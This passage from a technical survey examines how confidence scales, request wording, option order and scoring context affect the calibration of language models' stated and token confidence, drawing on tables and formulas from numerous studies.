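|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. The 842 questions came from ten model and question-set pairs, and in nine of them calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50. It stayed near the average accuracy, like Model A's constant 0.60 in the example of ten answers, which gave it a low ECE but poor discrimination. The uncertainty term here is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Resolution is 16% of that for stated confidence and 31% for sampling agreement.

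An evaluator who picked the signal with the lowest ECE would have picked the one least able to identify errors. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. On the full test data, the three ECE values ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to rank.

Sampling agreement takes about ten times as much computation, and the matched questions cover only 10 of the study's 30 combinations. On factual questions, the earliest layers that gave the probe a useful signal usually did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

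### The response scale

Numeric formats also differ from one another. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

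The confidence scores that the models gave most often were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct.

Dai and Wang then changed the number of steps, the endpoints and the regularity of the range. Their main measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Let H be the share of correct answers with confidence above a cutoff, such as 0.9, and F the share of wrong answers above it. Then

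meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cutoff, meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing it by d′, a measure of performance on the task itself, gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information the task performance makes available.

Efficiency peaked on a scale from 0 to 20. The averages below include a seventh, smaller model, Llama-3-8B.

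| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

All seven models did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95, and its ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the scales, so the change was in the confidence rather than the answers. The advantage also held at higher temperatures for the two models the researchers checked, and under two other wordings for GPT-5.2.

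This finding may not extend to other models and question sets. *I-CALM* (2026) tested four response scales with OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini on 14,267 factual questions. The scale made little difference, and the model was badly overconfident on all four. ECE was 0.41 on the 0–20 and 0–100 scales and 0.38 on the 0–1 scale, and Brier scores stayed between 0.34 and 0.36.

Moving the endpoints did more damage. Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 and then 60, and each time told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence at all. To compare scales, they converted each reply c on a scale from l to u:

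confidence = (c − l) / (u − l)

On the 60–100 scale, 80 is the midpoint, so it should mean 0.50. A model that writes 95 out of habit reports a confidence of 0.95 on the ordinary scale but 0.875 on this one. Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 had little effect on efficiency. Raising it to 60 lowered efficiency for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The models used only a small part of the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies spanned 3.1% of it, or little more than one point.

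Some of that drop may come from the measure, which keeps its cutoff at 0.9 after the scores are converted. A model that habitually answers 95 therefore clears the cutoff on the ordinary scale but misses it on the 60–100 scale. Dai and Wang list the need for a cutoff as a limitation of their study and suggest analyzing all cutoffs in future work.

Round numbers remained common on scales with unusual endpoints. On a 0–73 scale, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, down from 94.2% on 0–100. On a 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, depending on the model. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced every model's efficiency by 0.02.

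In the two open models that Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five received more than 92% of the token probability on the leading candidates for the confidence number. On the 0–20 scale, they received less than 70%. The researchers take this as support for the idea that models favour numbers that are common in their training text.

Clustering also makes ECE unstable. For GPT-5.2's confidence on one set of questions, the researchers got an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of answers. A reported improvement of 0.03 in ECE could come entirely from the choice of bins.

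### Rewording the request

Smaller changes to the request affect the number less. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. After each answer, they made a second call asking for the probability that it was correct. They label this score P(True), but the model writes the number, so it is a form of stated confidence. For the same answers, they also asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100 and, separately, for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

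| Model | New request | Average absolute change | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed a 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being correct | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being correct | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

The researchers excluded one question, so 4.0% is four answers out of 99 and 9.1% is nine. Rewording the request did not consistently raise or lower AUROC. The first reworded request raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. The second lowered Sonnet's to 0.909.

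Wording may not account for all of these changes. Sonnet ran at its provider's default temperature, so its scores could have changed even if the request had stayed the same. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when the same question was asked repeatedly with the same request, the standard deviation of a Claude model's scores averaged 0.021 on one question set and 0.127 on another. If scores are normally distributed, two draws differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, or 0.02 to 0.14 here. Sonnet's changes of 0.053 and 0.066 are within that range. DeepSeek ran at a temperature of zero, so wording is the more likely cause of its changes, although a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies.

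The timing of the request mattered more than its wording for DeepSeek. When it wrote its confidence together with the answer, its ECE was 0.029. When it gave its confidence in the second call, its average confidence was 0.776, its accuracy was 0.909, and its ECE rose to 0.133. Sonnet's ECE rose less, from 0.048 to 0.075, and its AUROC improved from 0.937 to 0.959, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.956 to 0.920. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares requests made before and after the model answers. Confidence was usually better calibrated and more predictive after the answer. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics.

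Sampling agreement did poorly in Meyer and colleagues' test, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. This appears to contradict Ghosh and colleagues' finding, but Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra answers, so their agreement score could take only four values. Stronger models may also repeat their mistakes more consistently. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, replacing a couple of questions could noticeably change any of these AUROC values. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably help.

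The number of errors depended heavily on the grading. A program first compared each answer with the reference answers, which gave an accuracy of 0.86 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Sonnet. The researchers then read every answer the program had marked wrong. Some were correct, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell", and one question, about the origin of French fries, had a disputed answer. This review eliminated five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and four of Sonnet's 12, raising their accuracies to 0.909 and 0.919. It could only raise accuracy, because the researchers did not recheck the answers marked correct.

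The same problem appeared in a smaller test of 100 claims from short biographies written by DeepSeek. An automatic judge marked 20 claims as contradicting Wikipedia, and a human check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the five confirmed contradictions, but five claims are too few for a firm estimate.

Scores were steadiest in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, revised 2026), a study of how models use web search. As a side check, Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 100 factual questions, using two versions of the confidence request. The first was to rate their confidence between 0 and 1, and the second was to accompany their answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Sonnet without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

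Kale reads this as evidence that the scores are reasonably stable, but it is only mildly reassuring because the two requests were worded almost identically. Squaring the correlations shows that one set of scores accounts for 71% to 77% of the variance in the other, which leaves about a quarter unexplained. Some of that could come from the model changing its answers, since both requests asked for the answer and the confidence together.

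Other checks compare only overall results. *I-CALM* tested four rewordings of the request, and the Brier score of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence ranged only from about 0.33 to 0.35. Individual scores may still have changed, because increases on some questions can cancel decreases on others.

Rewording can affect token confidence too. A second test in *I-CALM* used five versions of a prompt for multiple-choice questions. On the law questions, GPT-4o mini got about 61% wrong with every version. The ECE of its stated confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.47. The ECE of its token confidence was between 0.23 and 0.26 with four versions and 0.41 with the fifth. In this test, switching from stated confidence to token confidence to avoid the effects of wording would have increased those effects.

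### Why the results differ

One obvious difference is model strength. Ghosh and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, while Kale and Meyer and colleagues used much stronger ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time in response to a simple request. Xia and colleagues also found that larger models' scores were steadier across confidence requests. But model strength doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 also lost a quarter of its efficiency on the 60–100 scale.

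The studies also changed the request by very different amounts, which may help explain the gap in their results. Kale replaced one phrase with a near-synonym, while Ghosh and colleagues replaced a number with a label, and then with a decision that carried a penalty. Extra comparisons by Xia and colleagues fit this explanation, since scores agreed more when only the numeric scale or the key word changed than when the model had to choose a verbal expression. None of these studies gave the three formats from the Qwen test to a leading model, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the formats.

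Even small rewordings of the confidence request seem to change part of the process inside a model that produces the number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to particular internal components. Across three rewordings of the request, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same.

The choice of statistic adds to the confusion, because scores near the ceiling can look very stable by average absolute change and completely unstable by correlation. Suppose that a model gives every answer a score of either 0.95 or 1.00 with equal probability, and that two requests produce these scores independently. Half of the scores will differ between the requests, each by 0.05, so the average absolute change is only 0.025, which is smaller than any change Meyer and colleagues found. Yet the correlation between the two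 sets of scores is zero.

Scores can also change substantially while the correlation stays high. If a new request lowers every score by 0.20, the correlation is 1, but the average absolute change is 0.20. Kale's correlations can't rule out such a shift, and Meyer and colleagues' average changes don't show how well the answers kept their order. A study of wording needs both figures, along with a measure of how much scores vary when the same request is repeated.

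### Small shifts near a threshold

The average format effect in the medical study was about 0.03. Whether a shift that small matters depends on how many scores lie just above the threshold.

Suppose that a clinic sends out any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 and has a doctor check the rest. A new wording then lowers every score by 0.03. An answer moves to the doctor's pile if its old score was at least 0.90 but below 0.93. In general, for a threshold t and a drop of δ,

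decisions changed = number of answers with t ≤ confidence < t + δ

The table applies this to two sets of 100 answers. In the first, one answer has a confidence of 0.01, one has 0.02, and so on up to 1.00. In the second, 10 answers have a confidence of 0.80, 40 have 0.90, 35 have 0.95 and 15 have 1.00.

| Scores | Sent out before | Sent out after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 11 | 8 | 3 |
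| Clustered | 90 | 50 | 40 |

With clustered scores, the doctor's workload rises from 10 answers to 50, even though the answers, their order, and the AUROC are the same. Such clusters are realistic, since Llama 4 Maverick gave a confidence of exactly 90 to 35.6% of its answers in Dai and Wang's study.

A model that writes only multiples of 0.05 can't lower every score by 0.03. The average could still fall by 0.03 if 60 answers in 100 dropped from 0.95 to 0.90 and the others didn't change. If answers scoring below 0.95 go to the doctor, all 60 would then go.

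The clinic could reduce the risk by setting its threshold in a gap between clusters. With a threshold of 0.85, the 0.03 shift would change no decisions in the clustered example. But the clusters depend on the model and the scale, so the clinic would have to find the gap using the exact request it plans to use with patients, and find it again whenever it changes the request or the model.

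## How does the position of an answer among the options change confidence?

A developer who uses multiple-choice questions has to choose the order of the options. The same option often gets a different token confidence at A than at D, even though reordering the options doesn't change which answer is right. Token confidence therefore doesn't reflect only the chance that an answer is correct.

### Scoring an answer by its letter

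In the usual setup, the prompt lists the options after the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". An option's token confidence is then the probability of its letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. This method doesn't compute the probability of the option's text. If a model gives the letter A a high probability regardless of which option is listed there, the option at A gets extra confidence. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that treating the letter and the space before it as a single token changed test results more than reordering the options did.

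*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a preference for certain option letters. According to the summary in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), the 2023 paper explains that a main cause is that models give some letters more probability than others regardless of the text, and that an option's place in the list has further effects that vary by model and task. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) attributes the sensitivity to uncertainty combined with position. When a model is unsure which of its top options is right, their positions sway its choice.

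Most tests can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first place in the list, because A always comes first. Labelling the options in reverse order, from D to A, would separate the two. If the list began with "D. heat" and ended with "A. electrical", a model that favours the letter A would tend to choose "electrical", and one that favours the first place would tend to choose "heat".

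The position of an option can affect a model's answer even when the options have no letters. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small model that computes a score for each option directly instead of predicting a letter. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when they reordered the options. After they retrained it with a layout that gives every option the same position numbers, it changed its answer on 0.5%. Laya works differently from a chat model, so this doesn't show how much of a chat model's bias comes from position.

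### The radiator question

Ok and colleagues give an example from Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The question was what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The researchers rotated the list so that each option appeared once at each letter. The model answered A all four times. It was right in the original order, where A was "heat", and wrong in the other three:

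| Position of "heat" | Option at A | Confidence in "heat" | Confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Electrical | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | Solar | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| D | Light | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The model's average confidence in its three wrong answers was 0.60. An evaluator who used only the original order would have recorded a correct answer and missed the three wrong ones.

Position could have a very large effect on a single option. With "heat" at B and "solar" at D, "heat" and "electrical" got almost all the probability, leaving at most about 0.01 for "solar". When "solar" moved to A, it got 0.56. The ratio of its probability to that of "heat" rose from about 0.02 to 1.27, more than fiftyfold.

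### Separating content from position

A simple model of this effect treats the log-probability of an option as the sum of a content term and a position term. For option i at position k,

ln p = cᵢ + bₖ − ln Z

Here cᵢ depends only on the option's text, bₖ depends only on its position, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both text and position terms in a statistical model of how 189 language models answer multiple-choice questions.

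Suppose a question has two options, and the model would give the correct one a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5, based on content alone. Placing an option at A multiplies its odds by 4.

| Position of the correct option | Odds of the correct option | Its probability | Confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.857 | 0.857 (correct) |
| B | 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.727 (wrong) |

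Averaged over the two orders, the model's confidence in its chosen answer is 0.79 and its accuracy is 0.50. Without the position effect, the model would choose correctly in both orders with a confidence of 0.60. A position preference can therefore raise confidence while lowering accuracy.

Rotation removes the position term. With K options and K rotations, each option occupies each position exactly once, so its average log-probability is

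average ln p = cᵢ + (b₁ + … + b_K)/K − average ln Z

Only cᵢ differs between options. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum therefore leaves

confidence in option i = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

In the two-option example, the average of ln 6 and ln 0.375 is ln 1.5, which corresponds to the original probability of 0.60. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 0.565, so it only approximately removes the position effect.

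The two methods can differ much more than this. For the radiator question, suppose "heat" had a probability of 0.97 in the original order and the others had 0.01 each, while in each of the other three orders, every option except "heat" and the one at A had 0.005. Both methods choose "heat", but averaging probabilities gives it a confidence of 0.54 and averaging log-probabilities gives 0.89. Averaging log-probabilities sharply lowers the confidence in the other options because each was close to zero in most orders. Removing the position term doesn't make the result calibrated, so a developer still has to check it against graded answers.

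Averaging can improve calibration considerably when the position preference is strong. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after rounding its weights to 4 bits to save memory. The rounding gave it a strong preference for particular letters. Averaging its probabilities over four rotations of the options raised accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.09, but it required four runs per question instead of one.

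### When averaging fails

The derivation assumes that a position adds the same amount to every option. Some options break this assumption. For example, "All of the above" normally comes last, so a model may give it a boost at D that no other option gets there. If the position term bᵢₖ depends on the option i as well as the position k, its average over the positions can differ between options, and that difference stays in the final score.

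A model's confidence in an option can also depend on the options next to it. Rotation moves every option through every position but mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In the radiator question, "light" directly follows "heat" in three of the four rotations. If reading "heat" first makes the model more or less confident in "light", rotation won't cancel that effect.

Khan and colleagues checked for such remaining effects by averaging probabilities over four rotations of the original list and, separately, four rotations of the reversed list. With unrounded weights, the two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. Because the method averages probabilities, some of this disagreement could remain even if content and position did not interact.

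Position may also matter more on hard questions. Fei and colleagues' model includes a fallback set of position preferences that gains weight as a question gets harder for the language model. Rotating the options still cancels these preferences within a question, because their weight is the same for every order. But subtracting the same correction from every question would remove too little on hard questions and too much on easy ones.

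A few of the services Fei and colleagues used return log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens. If an option's letter isn't among them, the developer has no log-probability to average.

Ok and colleagues compared two corrections that need less computation on 41 open models. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides the model's probabilities by that preference. The reversal method runs each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Without correction, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the correct answer. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal method to 8.2.

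The reversal method eliminated about a third of the cases in which a model's answer depended on the order of the options, while PriDe eliminated almost none. However, reversal often made a model consistently choose the same wrong answer. It raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points.

### Many changed answers, little change in the average

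Researchers often summarize the effect of order with a flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. Studies define it differently, and those that try more orders usually find more flips. Khan and colleagues tried eight orders and found that the answer changed at least once on 77% of questions for the unrounded Qwen3-0.6B and 55% for Qwen3-1.7B. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that flips become more common as the number of options grows from 2 to 20, and that reordering mostly changes which of the few options the model already ranks highest it chooses.

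Accurate models have less room to flip. If an answer changes between orders, at least one of the answers must be wrong. With K rotations, this gives

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 98% accurate on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 8% of them.

Recent commercial models also give different answers when a question is repeated with the options in the same order. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 exam questions, repeated them with the options in one order, and compared the effect of repeating with the effect of reordering the options.

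| Model | Answers changed on repeating | Answers changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question with the options in the same order. A researcher who compared different orders without repeating any of them would have mistaken mostly random changes for an effect of position.

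Low confidence is a useful warning that an answer may flip when the options are reordered. In Khan and L's test of Laya, 54% of the answers in the lowest third by confidence flipped, compared with 16% in the middle third and 8% in the highest. Ok and colleagues found that the gap in probability between the two most probable letters separated questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers didn't, with a median AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was lower, at 0.70, for separating flipped questions from those the model got wrong in every order. The model still tended to be more confident in these consistently wrong answers than in the ones that flipped.

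A test average can hide nearly all of the effect of option order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on questions about social groups. The questions did not give enough information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". The model answered 1,402 questions in all three rotations of their options. On 7.8% of them, it switched between naming a group and choosing "unknown" depending on the rotation. Yet using one fixed rotation instead of all three changed the overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points.

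The average barely changes because increases and decreases on individual questions mostly cancel out. A bias against the first position makes "unknown" less likely when it is listed first and more likely when it is listed elsewhere, and a test usually contains both cases. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling medical options changed accuracy by less than one point, possibly for the same reason. Such a result suggests that option order has little effect on the test average, but the order could still change the answer to any one patient's question.

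Small changes in an average can still decide whether a model passes a test. Han had decided in advance that passing required a rate of at least 93%. Across ten ways of assigning the rotations to a larger set of 8,139 questions, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the same model failed eight times and passed twice.

Han measured the model's choices, not its confidence, and flip rates also don't detect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If an option's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still chooses it, but a clinic with a threshold of 0.90 would now send the answer to a doctor. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring the variance of each option's probability over all possible orders, which would detect such changes.

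### Stated confidence hardly moves

All of these results concern choices or token probabilities. Direct tests of option order on stated confidence appear to be rare. In one, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,502 exam questions in four orders, with the correct option once in each position, and collected five replies per order. They averaged the stated confidence within each order and measured how much the averages differed:

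spread across orders = √[average over questions of max(V − w/5, 0)]

V is the variance of a question's four averages. Chance alone is expected to contribute w/5 to V, where w is the variance among replies to the same order.

The spread in stated confidence across answer positions was only 0.018, or about 2 percentage points. It was 0.016 on a harder test with ten options, and 0.011 for another model, Ministral-3-8B. From these spreads alone, stated confidence seems far less sensitive to position than letter probabilities are.

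The table shows why this is misleading. It groups questions by Qwen3-14B's most common answer in each order, and compares stated confidence with the output of a probe that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state.

| Answers across the four orders | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Answer changed with the order | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
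| Same wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

When reordering the options changed the model's answer, its stated confidence still averaged 0.85, although two incompatible answers can't both have an 85% chance of being correct. Stated confidence stayed steady because the model gave about 0.9 for nearly everything. Xia and colleagues found similarly steady but unresponsive scores. The probe's scores moved almost three times as much across orders (0.051), yet the probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.857 against 0.729) and a lower ECE (0.030 against 0.085).

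These models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading models. A model whose stated confidence varied more from question to question might also be more sensitive to the answer's position.

### Does listing wrong options lower confidence?

Showing options at all is a bigger change than reordering them. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models factual questions with and without a list of options and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each list contained the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, and the models were told that the correct answer was among them. The idea came from psychology, where asking people to consider alternatives can reduce their overconfidence.

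| Model and question set | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

On the difficult SimpleQA questions, ECE fell sharply for every model when options were added, but ECE can fall because accuracy rises as well as because confidence falls. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4o mini, this gives an average confidence of about 83% without options and 79% with them, a fall of only about 4 points. Its accuracy rose by 39 points, so most of the improvement in ECE came from easier questions rather than better judgement.

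On the easier TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, which can be only part of the explanation. At 95.6% accuracy, even 100% confidence on every answer would give an ECE of only about 0.044, so nearly half of the 0.083 must come from answers on which the model was not confident enough.

A fairer test of the psychological idea would keep the answer fixed and ask for confidence in it with and without the alternatives shown. Chhikara's results do show that calibration on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to calibration on open ones. GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.037 when it was given four answers that included the right one, and 0.450 without the list. A clinic's patients don't supply such a list, so the second figure is more relevant there.

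## Does the text around an answer change confidence in it?

The text before an answer can include a list of options, an instruction, a label such as "Answer:" and the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Token confidence is the probability of an answer given all of this text, so an evaluator has to choose a scoring context, the text that precedes the answer when its probability is measured.

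### One answer, three scoring contexts

Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, which gives 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each model received Tian and colleagues' request for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, and wrote both in one reply.
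2. The researchers graded the guess against reference answers.
3. They placed the same guess after three different texts and computed its token confidence each time, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.
4. They compared each token confidence score with the stated confidence.

Only the scoring context changed, while the guess, its stated confidence and its grade stayed the same. The first context was the bare question followed by "Answer:", all in the user's message. The second moved "Answer:" to the start of the model's reply. The third was the original request with a reply beginning "Guess:", after which the model had originally written its answer.

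| Scoring context | Average token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Original request, then "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Average token confidence rose almost fivefold between the first context and the third, but average ECE barely changed. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the first context and above accuracy in all 20 in the third. For a model with an accuracy of 0.44, the average confidence would be 0.29 too low in the first context and 0.29 too high in the third. Which context gives better calibration therefore depends largely on the model's accuracy. The third context was better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of those with accuracy below 0.5.

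The rise in AUROC shows that the order of the answers changed as well as the level of the scores. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, was 0.134 ahead of token confidence in the first context but 0.055 behind it in the third.

Across the 20 combinations, the gap in AUROC between the two measures shifted by an average of 0.189, compared with an average gap of 0.145 in the first context. For ECE, the average shift was 0.287 and the average gap in the first context was 0.304. Two teams could therefore disagree about which measure is better for the same answers from the same model, only because they read the token probabilities in different contexts.

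The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. In those models, the third context raised AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations.

### Why the instruction mattered more than the starting point

The third context differs from the second in both the instruction and the label before the answer. To separate their effects, Kim and Kang paired each of four instructions with each label.

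| Instruction | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Average confidence after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Original request without the probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full original request | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. The label mattered when there was no instruction, but hardly at all once the model was told to be brief. Asking for a probability raised average token confidence after "Guess:" from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changed the AUROC.

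A likely reason is that a chat model with no instruction tends to reply in a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer is then a product of two things:

token confidence = P(short reply) × P(this answer, given a short reply)

Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of replying briefly to one question, and a 0.9 chance of giving the right answer if it does. For a second question, these chances are 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair gives token confidence scores of 0.09 and 0.20, so the less certain answer ranks higher. An instruction to be brief raises the chance of a short reply to nearly 1 for both questions, and the scores become about 0.9 and 0.5.

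Kim and Kang did not test this explanation directly, but their multiple-choice results fit it. Even the plainest multiple-choice prompt told the model to reply with a single letter. The average shift in AUROC was only 0.043, and which measure was better never changed. Qwen3.5-9B still had large shifts, so the form of the reply may not explain everything.

Token confidence in an answer also depends on where the model wrote it. The researchers had each model answer every question a second time, with only the instruction to give a short guess. In the first context, the two sets of answers had nearly the same average token confidence. In the third, the answers originally written there averaged 0.187 higher than the second set. This difference is partly expected, because greedy decoding selects an answer for being probable in the context where the model writes it.

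A confidence threshold set on a model's own answers is therefore too strict for answers from another prompt or another model. Recalibration doesn't solve the problem either. A correction fitted in one context and applied in the other gave Brier scores 0.05 to 0.15 worse on average than a correction fitted in the context where it was applied.

### Giving the model an answer to rate

Stated confidence can depend on the text of the answer too. Kim and Kang put an answer they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. They did not tell the model who had written the answer.

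For quiz questions with several accepted spellings, models gave the main reference answer 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. When models answered the questions themselves, 77% of their correct answers matched the main spelling and 18% matched the alternative.

Correctness had a smaller effect. Confidence averaged 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two scores were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer scored higher. On the quiz questions, the wrong answers scored 0.019 higher than the right ones when the right ones used the alternative spelling.

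The models reported low confidence, 0.183 on average, in nonsensical answers taken from other questions. But on questions a model had got wrong, its confidence in its own wrong answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct answer.

These comparisons are harder than a typical test. The models' accuracy was only 0.236 on the questions with a plausible wrong answer, so they often couldn't identify the right one. But a model that can't identify the right answer should give both answers low confidence, and confidence in the plausible wrong answers averaged 0.761.

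### A checklist for comparisons

Kim and Kang turned their results into a list of what researchers should report when they compare stated and token confidence. The last column gives the evidence behind each item.

| Item | What to report | Effect in their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Answers scored 0.187 higher where the model wrote them |
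| Scored answer | That the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference instead moved the ECE gap by up to 0.224 |
| Scoring context | The full prompt, the chat format and where the answer starts | Moved the gap by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC |
| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities are combined | Moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and the answer format | Moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the first context and 0.005 in the third |
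| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | ECE depends on accuracy, and its shift had no fixed direction |
| ECE method | The formula and the bins | Moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for the gap, from the same answers | Of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC, 8 held up |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording, if the model rates a given answer | Spelling changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

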